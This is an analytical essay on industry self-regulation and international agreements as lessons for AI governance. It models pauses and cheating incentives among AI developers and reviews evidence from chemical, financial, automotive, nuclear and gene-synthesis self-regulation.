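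An outsider can cause harm without being selfish or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take a certain step alone, and each makes its own imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. If each acts on its own judgment, the most optimistic one decides for the group, so the step happens more often than it should.

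In an example with invented numbers, publishing a model's weights would do harm worth 1, and each developer's estimate of the value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly think that publication was beneficial 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer thinks so is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten. A group of five could bring the risk back to 16 per cent if each developer published only when it estimated the benefit at more than about 0.8.

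Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should lean towards conformity, for example by sharing their evidence or following a group decision. A developer that wants to publish could also ask why several well-informed rivals have not done so. The unilateralist's curse is weaker when all the developers rely on the same evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes. But a rule that lets any one developer block a step gives the decision to the most pessimistic developer.

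### When it pays to cheat

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine an agreement between two powers or blocs. The guarantees would come from a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had been used for or block forbidden work.

They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. If one side cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the agreement and race. Winning is worth W, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. With a probability d of catastrophe and a probability q that the side that cheats first wins the race, cheating pays if

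W × (1 − d) × q > 1.

If the value of winning, W, is 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a side gains by cheating only if it expects to win at least 74 per cent of the time. If W is 2, the figure falls to 56 per cent. Quick detection makes the agreement more stable by keeping the cheat's chance of winning close to a half. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even a side that is certain to win gains nothing by cheating. The paper prints that level of risk as 1/W, but solving the inequality gives 1 − 1/W, which is one in three when W is 1.5.

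The result depends heavily on the assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by another state to catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74 per cent threshold would drop to 61 per cent.

Preventing violations in hardware is not clearly safer than detecting them. Under an agreement that relies on detection, both sides keep chips that they could immediately use for forbidden work, so a breakdown could start a very fast race. Chips that block forbidden work avoid this, but a state that got around the block would have a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

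The same calculation shows why a leader might refuse to sign. With W at 1.5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. It would join if it thought the risk was above about 17 per cent, or if the weaker side offered it enough concessions.

### Why a verified pause may not last

A deal that deters cheating at first may stop doing so later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop capability research and continue safety research, but they keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power to do it with. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After a year it would need 8.6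 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

In the model, each country's payoff is 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. If a country detects cheating in time, it restarts its own research and both get the race payoff. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent. As the time available for detection shrinks, keeping the chance at that level takes more intensive monitoring. This monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start, 1.46 at month 18 and 1.80 at month 24. Mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept the monitoring by month 24.

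| Case in Gan's model | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

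Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The main example also assumes milder risks for both countries than the underlying scenario does. With the scenario's risks, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, the leader would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after the pause ended, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing by cheating.

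More generally, a fixed inspection standard can become inadequate even if neither country breaks a rule. A detection time of ten months would be good enough at the start of this pause but too slow a year later. Even if inspections met the standard that makes cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

### Whether outsiders make restraint pointless

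Restraint by some developers can still help when others stay outside the agreement. In the ten-developer example, three signatories are better off than they would be without an agreement, and the seven outsiders are even better off. When one developer alone can cause a disaster, restraint by five signatories lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 40 to 23 per cent.

Outsiders can undo that reduction by becoming more dangerous in response, perhaps because they take over the signatories' customers or hire their researchers. Each of the five outsiders would have to raise its own risk from 5 to 9.75 per cent to bring the yearly chance back to 40 per cent. Anyone who claims that outsiders cancel out the signatories' restraint therefore has to show that outsiders respond about that strongly.

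Restraint can increase the risk of disaster when the first developer to finish shapes what happens next. Consider a careful developer with a 5 per cent risk of disaster and a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, and a careless rival with a 30 per cent risk. If only the winner's model matters, the total risk is 12.5 per cent. Suppose the careful developer slows down and cuts its own risk to 2 per cent. If its chance of finishing first falls to 50 per cent, the total risk rises to 16 per cent. If its chance falls only to 65 per cent, the total risk drops to 11.8 per cent. Whether slowing down reduces the total risk depends on how much safety the careful developer gains for the lead it gives up.

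This case for racing also assumes that the rival would stop if the careful developer won. If the rival would finish its model anyway and run the same 30 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 33.5 per cent when both continue and 30 per cent when the careful developer drops out. A company that says it must stay at the frontier because others are less careful therefore has to explain how being first would restrain them.

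Gan's simulations also depend heavily on this assumption. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, racing carries an 80 per cent probability of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and puts the spare computing power into safety research, the probability falls to 29 per cent. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 per cent, so most of the benefit does not require the follower's cooperation. If the follower continues until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 per cent.

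The form of restraint also matters. Gan tested a monthly limit on risk, which is close to what a risk threshold would impose. The limit reduced the risk from the leader's programme alone from 75 to 65 per cent. With the follower racing, it raised global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, even assuming that the first arrival ends the danger. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. A pause at the beginning uses up the lead while both countries' models are less capable.

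A leader can also reduce the danger from outsiders by sharing what it learns about safety. If the leader pauses and both countries eventually run to completion, the probability of catastrophe is 94 per cent when the follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate. It falls to 62 per cent when the follower learns at the leader's normal rate, and to 47 per cent when the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety advances.

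## Statistical studies of self-regulation in the chemical industry

Economic models predict that self-regulation programmes will promise little, attract firms with poor records and let outsiders free ride. Researchers can test these predictions fairly directly in the American chemical industry by comparing the emissions of firms inside and outside its voluntary programme, Responsible Care. The industry's main trade association launched the programme in 1989, and the US government has required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987.

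### What members promised

The chemical industry started Responsible Care because the public had stopped trusting it. Between 1980 and 1990, a period that included the Bhopal gas leak, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Lenox notes that the trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, also hoped to avoid costly government intervention. The association made participation a condition of membership.

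According to King and Lenox (2000), *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, firms had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but set no limit on emissions. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no figure. A firm could comply either by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

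Firms also judged their own progress, as frontier AI developers do under their safety frameworks. Each sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. According to *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash, 2002), only a consultant saw the individual results at first, and the association set no deadline for carrying out the codes until 1996. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a member, but by its own account it had never done so.

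Competition law limits such penalties. The association also depended on its members' fees, and its directors were executives of member firms.

### Who joined, and how quickly they cut pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and classed plants that emitted more as dirty for their type.

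In 1990, members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms. They also tended to pollute more than other firms of their type. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want, here firms that could join to improve their reputation without facing any outside check.

The evidence of adverse selection is weaker than it looks, though, because most members already belonged to the association when it made Responsible Care compulsory, so they never chose the programme separately. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that about 89 per cent of members' plants belonged to firms that had been in the association in 1988 and 1989. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean firms left. A programme meant to raise standards also has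 to include firms with low standards, so having dirty members is a failure only if they don't improve.

Members improved, but more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test comparing each firm with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between firms. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test could easily miss a real effect, because it relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up members' progress than that it had slowed it.

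The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began cutting faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, the programme did reduce pollution, but comparing members with non-members would not show this. In this case, non-members did not undo the members' efforts.

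The plants reported all of these figures themselves. If members reported more carefully than other firms, they would look dirtier than they were. Comparing a firm's emissions over time solves this problem only if the firm keeps reporting them in the same way. A firm that began to measure its emissions better after joining could reduce them without its reported figures falling.

### Allowing for the reasons firms joined

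Even if the programme changed nothing, it would look harmful if firms joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, and effective if they joined because they already planned to clean up. To separate the programme's effect from these motives, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that would lead a firm to join but would not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying.

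Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied how membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, affected toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Their data covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted membership from facts about a firm's other plants, the firm's past membership and how common membership was in its line of business, then estimated the effect of the predicted part of membership on pollution. For example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might give Dow Chemical a reason to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey would not directly affect emissions in Louisiana.

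| Estimate | Members' pollution per employee, compared with similar non-members' |
|---|---|
| No correction for reasons for joining | About 25% higher |
| Corrected, all plants | 5% higher, not significant |
| Corrected, firms with several plants | 3% higher, not significant |
| Corrected, 1990–1995 | 7% higher, weakly significant |
| Corrected, 1990–1992 | 9% higher, weakly significant |
| Corrected, 1993–1995 | 5% higher, not significant |
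| Corrected, 1996–1998 | 2% higher, not significant |
| Corrected, 1999–2001 | 9% higher, weakly significant |

Most of the original gap came from the kinds of firms that joined. The increase of 7 to 9 per cent appears only in some of the estimates for separate periods, and there it is only weakly significant. If membership had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. Pollution per employee across all plants fell by an average of 6 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel about a year of progress. The main estimate's margin of error runs from a 2 per cent reduction in pollution to a 12 per cent increase, so any benefit from membership was probably small.

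Neither version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study found that membership reduced pollution on average. Before adjustment, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 per cent for non-members. But members' plants were about three times as polluting per employee on average, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for each plant's pollution the year before, its size, its line of business and its owner's reasons for joining. They later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The large change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

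The method also assumes that plants owned by the same firm do not share what they learn about reducing pollution. If Dow applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, the estimate would be wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of such sharing in their statistical checks, although no check can rule it out.

They could not establish why membership might increase pollution. Regulators may have watched members less closely, or firms may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Evidence on other voluntary pollution programmes is also mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful.

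### How the programme protected the industry's reputation

Responsible Care seems to have worked much better for the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) used a sample of 735 firms to study 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone. It measured how far the share prices of other chemical firms moved from their expected level over five days after each accident.

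Before Bhopal, the average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent lost by the firm that had the accident. After the programme began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

Barnett and King tested whether investors had simply forgotten Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. They also found that before Responsible Care, an accident at an association member did more damage to other firms than an accident at a non-member, and that this difference disappeared afterwards. This makes a general change in the stock market a less likely explanation.

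The programme protected non-members' share prices as much as members'. Outsiders were therefore free riding, but the programme survived. Barnett and King do not establish why firms kept paying for a benefit they could have had for free. One possibility is that large firms put pressure on their suppliers, since chemical companies sell much of their output to one another.

An accident hurts other firms mainly when it changes what people believe about the industry, so a programme can protect a reputation without reducing emissions. Someone who has toured the local plant and knows its risks may conclude less about the industry from a fire there. The first Responsible Care code concerned such outreach. Firms held thousands of plant tours, and one city manager said after visiting an Exxon plant, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." The association also spent millions of dollars on advertising.

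Barnett and King did not measure outreach directly, but Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized firms that support their explanation. Some firms barely changed how they managed pollution and others reorganised it thoroughly, but nearly all increased their contact with local communities. Many interviewees said this contact was the whole purpose of the programme.

If people had overestimated the danger after Bhopal, the public would have benefited from better information. But if their fears were accurate, reassuring them would have removed a useful source of pressure on the industry. Share prices are not evidence of which case is true, because investors gain from a calmer public either way.

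### Accidents and outside certification

Pollution may also be the wrong test for a programme that began in response to an accident. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in Responsible Care improved safety. This is the best evidence for the programme, especially because the programme did not yet require outside certification. The finding is compatible with the disappointing pollution results, since managers may have prioritised the codes most closely connected with Bhopal.

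Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used pressure from pollution rules to predict which firms joined Responsible Care. Their result therefore also depends on the assumption that this pressure had no effect of its own on accidents. But a firm that rebuilds part of a plant to meet a pollution rule may also make the plant safer. In that case, they would have credited Responsible Care with an improvement that the rule caused.

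The association strengthened its checks gradually. In 1994 it offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. By July 2000 about half the members had taken part. The reviewers checked, for example, that a firm had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The firm decided who could see the report. From 1998, each member had to set at least one performance goal and publish its progress. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on some aspects of their performance and send the ranking to every member.

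After King and Lenox's study, the association strengthened the programme by changing its leadership, introducing outside verification and creating a system for disciplining members, as King recounts in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger date the certification requirement to 2002, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, treat certification as mandatory from 2005.

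Li and colleagues used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in accidents at members' plants after certification became mandatory with the change at other plants over the same years. They found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study may have missed a modest improvement. If members' plants were already safer, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found, certification also had less room to improve safety.

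King is more optimistic, citing his own later research, which found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared in 2005, the year certification became mandatory according to Li and colleagues, so it probably did not measure the effect of that change. King also credits his earlier study with helping to bring about the reforms, so he has some stake in their success.

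Chemical distributors, which store and transport other firms' products, adopted tougher enforcement sooner. Their association started its own code in 1991 and later made outside checks compulsory. It ended the membership of three firms in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies for review, and of nine more after introducing on-site inspections in 1998. Nash explains that Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check their distributors, and distributors wanted one common inspection instead of separate ones from every manufacturer. A distributor that failed could lose business, a much stronger penalty than embarrassment at a trade meeting. Nash knew of no study of whether the distributors' stricter system reduced harm.

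### From routine pollution to rare disasters

None of these studies can measure a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. Barnett and King left Bhopal out of their sample because it was so extreme, and King and Lenox judged even ordinary accidents too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance.

King and Lenox's data contain about 22,500 observations, each covering one plant for one year. Suppose, as an invented example, that every plant had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster each year, and that a safety programme halved that chance. The chance of finding no disaster in the data would be 80 per cent without the programme and 89 per cent with it. Researchers would usually see no disaster in either case, so they could not tell that the programme had halved the risk.

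Routine emissions and small accidents are easier to count, but they do not reliably show how likely a catastrophe is. A plant can control its daily emissions well and still neglect emergency equipment it almost never uses, or have a mediocre pollution record but excellent protection against a large leak. AI safety frameworks mainly address severe, rare harms, so several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that they work.

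## Case histories from finance, cars, nuclear power, gene synthesis and ozone protection

A single disaster can leave a detailed record, even when such disasters are too rare for statistical studies to measure. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, auditors could establish which limits it had accepted, who had checked them and what its supervisors had known.

Only three of the five cases are self-regulation in the strict sense: the European carmakers' promise on emissions, the American nuclear industry's inspection body, and the DNA makers' screening consortium. In the finance case, a government agency ran the scheme, but the banks chose whether to join, measured their own risk and could leave. The ozone treaty is binding law between states, but it is relevant because its negotiators planned from the start for states that did not join.

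### Five investment banks and a voluntary supervisor

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, the companies that trade securities for themselves and their customers. In the early 2000s it had no legal authority over the holding companies that owned the largest ones. Mary Schapiro, who took over as head of the SEC after the financial crisis, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report* (2010) that these parent companies had faced no capital requirements and no supervision of the whole group.

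A broker-dealer must hold a minimum amount of net capital, which is roughly its net worth after deductions for assets that could lose value or be hard to sell. The SEC had always prescribed the deductions for securities. In 2004, its *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* let a firm choose to calculate these deductions with its own mathematical models if its parent company accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. Five investment banks that had no other group supervisor joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

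The SEC expected the models to reduce deductions by about 40 per cent on average, according to a passage quoted in *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak, 2012). Suppose a broker-dealer has a net worth of $10 billion and prescribed deductions of $5 billion (the figures are invented), which leaves net capital of $5 billion. If its own models cut the deductions to $3 billion, its net capital rises to $7 billion, although its assets are the same. The parent company could then move up to $2 billion into other businesses without the broker-dealer falling below the old minimum.

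The parent companies also had to report a capital ratio every month, calculated under an international standard for banks. The SEC expected a ratio of at least 10 per cent, though this was not a legal requirement, according to GAO's *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. A bank that fell below 10 per cent had to notify the SEC, whose staff said they would then have demanded a remedy. The SEC chose the 10 per cent figure, but the banks' own models helped determine how much risk was counted in the ratio.

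Few people checked the results. When the programme closed, ten of its roughly 21 staff monitored the banks. They met each bank's risk managers monthly but did not rate its risk management. They also relied on balance sheets that the banks prepared and outside auditors reviewed. Lehman used this reliance to hide the size of its debts. At the end of reporting periods, it recorded certain short-term loans as sales, which temporarily took tens of billions of dollars off its balance sheet without the SEC's knowledge.

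Bear Stearns was a different kind of failure, because it collapsed while meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The liquidity rule required a bank to be able to survive for a year without short-term unsecured borrowing. It did not cover the loss of secured borrowing, and in March 2008 lenders refused Bear Stearns even loans backed by safe securities worth more than the loan.

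The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that before Bear Stearns joined the programme, SEC staff knew that its mortgage investments had grown for years and exceeded its own internal limits. They also knew that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities and sat close to the traders they were supposed to restrain. SEC staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its debt, and the SEC approved it for the programme before finishing its inspection.

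The SEC division that ran the programme rejected the audit as fundamentally flawed. The audit was not designed to find the cause of the collapse, and the Inspector General did not claim that weak supervision had caused it. But Schapiro later accepted much of the criticism. She said the programme's managers avoided second-guessing a bank's business judgment as long as the bank met the capital rules and followed its own procedures. Lehman apparently treated its internal risk limits as guidelines that managers could exceed with the right approvals.

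Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, ended the programme in September 2008. He concluded in the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work", and argued that the banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked had weakened the supervisors' authority. There was little left to supervise by then, because Bear Stearns had been sold in a rescue, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

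Cox's explanation is plausible but convenient, because he blamed a gap in the law the same day the agency published an audit criticising how it had used its existing powers. Compulsory supervision also failed in these years. IndyMac, a savings bank, kept satisfactory ratings from its regulator despite repeated concerns about its capital, and GAO found that many large institutions under compulsory rules held too little capital because their risk models underestimated losses. The case is good evidence against letting a company measure its own risk without a strong outside check, but weaker evidence that a legal duty alone would have saved the banks.

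Firms outside the programme account for little of the failure, because the banks that collapsed were inside it. Hedge funds remained outside and typically faced no capital requirements.

### How far the programme caused the banks' debts

Many critics blamed the SEC's 2004 rule for the banks' high leverage. Leverage is the ratio of a company's total assets to its shareholders' equity, so a bank with leverage of 30 to 1 loses all its equity if its assets fall by about 3.3 per cent. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in March 2009, the law professor John Coffee argued that the SEC had in effect abandoned its capital rule and "deferred to a system of self-regulation". In a common version of this story, the SEC lifted a limit of 12 to 1 and the banks' leverage quickly rose above 30 to 1.

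That version confuses two ratios. The 12 to 1 figure compared a broker-dealer's debts with its net capital, while the 30 to 1 figure compared the whole group's assets with its equity. Broker-dealers could also choose a different test based on what their customers owed them, and most of those that held customer accounts did so. GAO found that neither the parent companies nor their broker-dealers had faced an explicit limit on leverage of the second kind, before or after 2004. It also compiled the leverage of four of the five banks from their annual reports:

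| Year | Goldman Sachs | Morgan Stanley | Lehman Brothers | Merrill Lynch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 34.5 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| 2003 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 17.2 |
| 2004 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 | 21.8 |
| 2006 | 23.4 | 31.7 | 26.2 | 21.6 |
| 2007 | 26.2 | 33.4 | 30.7 | 31.9 |

Three of the four banks had higher leverage in 1998 than in 2006, so the old rule had not prevented high leverage. Merrill Lynch's leverage hardly changed between 2004 and 2006 and then jumped in a single year, which is hard to attribute to a rule adopted three years earlier. But all four were more leveraged in 2007 than in 2004. Kwak notes that 1998 is not a reassuring comparison, because the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management caused a crisis that year.

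Kwak mainly argues that the rule did loosen the limit by changing how firms calculated their capital. A firm that deducts less for risk can support more debt with the same money. SEC staff replied that the broker-dealers generally had not used the change to take larger positions, and that most of their leverage came from lending to customers against collateral. Officials at one of the banks said that it had reduced its deductions, but that market conditions and business opportunities had probably driven its rising leverage. The SEC and the banks both had reason to play down the rule's effect. But Kwak, who had criticised the rule in a book, also thought its effect on leverage might have been small and that nobody could say how large it was.

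For a company's risk threshold, the method of calculation matters as much as the leverage. A new method could allow more risk even if the official minimum stayed the same.

### European carmakers and the 140-gram promise

In the mid-1990s, European Union governments wanted to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, known as ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008. The European Commission accepted the offer and recorded it in a recommendation in February 1999.

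The industry's limit was 20 grams weaker than the governments' goal. The governments expected car taxes and fuel-economy labels to deliver the rest, which partly explains the gap. It is still a fairly clear example of companies volunteering less than governments had asked for, even when a law was possible.

ACEA worried about outsiders, so it made its promise conditional on foreign manufacturers doing the same. The Commission obtained matching promises from the Japanese and Korean associations, which accepted 140 grams for 2009. This was a sensible way to handle free riding, and it removed the carmakers' most obvious excuse for failure, that rivals had refused to take part.

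Monitoring was also good for a voluntary scheme. National authorities collected emissions figures when owners registered new cars, and the Commission published regular progress reports. But the promise applied to ACEA's members as a group, and no manufacturer had a public target of its own. A company that sold more large cars could leave the others to make up the difference, and it faced no fine if they didn't.

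In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss the target and said it would propose a law. The average new car sold in the EU emitted about 159 grams that year and about 154 grams in 2008. The industry had achieved roughly 70 per cent of the promised cut from 186 to 140 grams. Five of the 32 grams came in the final year, when fuel was expensive, France had begun to tax high-emission cars and the EU was preparing the law. Some of the earlier improvement would probably have happened without a promise, since diesel cars were already becoming more popular.

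The law followed in April 2009 as Regulation 443/2009. It set an average of 130 grams, which applied in stages from 2012 and in full from 2015. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and the law also covered foreign companies that sold cars in the EU. From 2019 the penalty was €95 for each gram above the target, multiplied by the number of cars sold. A company that sold a million cars and missed by five grams would owe €475 million.

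The industry average reached 140 grams in 2010, two years late, and fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early. By 2015 it was about 120 grams. The industry did much better than in the voluntary period, although fuel prices, taxes and technology also changed.

Official figures exaggerate the law's success, however, because manufacturers learned how to get good results in the laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and about 40 per cent more in 2015. Between those years the official average fell from about 170 to 120 grams, or 29 per cent. Adjusted for the gap in each year, the fall was less than 10 per cent. The law's large fines gave companies a stronger reason to exploit the test as well as to meet the limit.

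### Nuclear inspectors from rival companies

The American nuclear industry has the best-known claim to successful self-regulation. In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter's commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the electricity companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

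The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still decides how much risk is acceptable and inspects plants. Behrens and Özcan note that operators must keep the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million per reactor-year, and that nobody may build or run a plant without a licence, which the regulator can withdraw. INPO's standards go beyond this legal minimum and cover how well a company runs its plant day to day.

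The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) enforces its standards through peer inspection. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant. They watch operators at work, interview staff, examine maintenance and compare what they see with the standards. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the results with the company's chief executive. It also tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare, so a manager with a poor grade has to face others who know about it. INPO does not make the grades public, and argues that this confidentiality lets people at the plants speak more freely.

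Financial incentives add to the pressure from embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, requires its members to belong to INPO and uses INPO's grades in setting premiums. Because the insurer would have to pay for a damaged plant, its owners have a financial interest in how carefully the others operate. Under federal law, if an accident at one reactor causes harm beyond a certain amount, the operators of all the others must contribute to the compensation, up to a limit per reactor.

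In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how these connections made companies willing to correct one another. Another accident like Three Mile Island could have ended nuclear power in the United States, however well the other plants were run. The companies also had little to lose from sharing what they knew, because most sold electricity in their own regions, often as monopolies, and did not compete for the same customers.

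INPO's peer pressure still needed the backing of the regulator's power to shut plants down. For several years INPO pressed Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board and blamed its senior management, and the top executives soon left.

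Safety indicators improved greatly over the following two decades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often indicate equipment faults or mistakes, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry consortia as key to improving safety in both nuclear power and aviation. INPO's share of the improvement is difficult to separate from the effects of the regulator's tighter rules after 1979 and operators' growing experience. Operators also profited from fewer shutdowns because their plants could sell more electricity.

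INPO's reviews and the NRC's inspections both missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The damage had developed over several years.

Every company that operated a commercial reactor in the United States joined INPO, so the only outsiders were foreign. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 damaged public confidence in nuclear power everywhere, although no American inspector could have entered the plant. Operators responded in 1989 by creating the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which extended peer reviews to other countries but had no insurer or regulator behind it as strong as those behind INPO.

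### DNA makers and the customers they turn away

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A researcher sends a sequence of the four chemical letters that make up DNA, and the company mails back the molecule. The same service could help someone build a dangerous virus without a sample of it. In 2009, several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen their orders.

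Each member compares the requested sequence with databases of genes from regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist decides whether the sequence is dangerous, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks that the customer is a genuine organisation with a legitimate use for the material. It can refuse the order or contact the authorities.

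The companies wrote this protocol themselves, although American government guidance from 2010 recommended a similar approach. Members mostly check their own compliance. A member that ignored the protocol could lose its place in the consortium and some of its reputation, but would not be fined. Screening also costs money, particularly to pay the specialists who review false alarms. As DNA gets cheaper to make, that work accounts for a larger share of the price.

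The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, which is unusually wide coverage for a voluntary scheme. Screening may still remove much less than 80 per cent of the danger, because somebody who wants to make a weapon would look for a supplier that does not check, while ordinary customers choose on price, speed or quality. If one in five orders could go to a company without screening, an informed attacker's chance of finding such a company might be close to 100 per cent.

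American rules on dangerous pathogens restrict the possession of complete genetic material that can produce certain infectious viruses, and export controls cover some foreign sales. But within the United States, a company outside the consortium could legally sell many shorter fragments of dangerous viruses without screening the order. A buyer with the necessary skills might join the fragments. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, may eventually let some users avoid the supplier.

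Membership does not guarantee effective screening either. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, disguised by methods such as splitting the sequence between orders and hiding it among harmless DNA. Thirty-six of the suppliers, including consortium members, sent the fragments. Because the researchers were experts working with permission, the test shows what a skilled buyer could obtain, not how often real attackers succeed. But it suggests that the gap between members and outsiders was smaller than the consortium's protocol implied.

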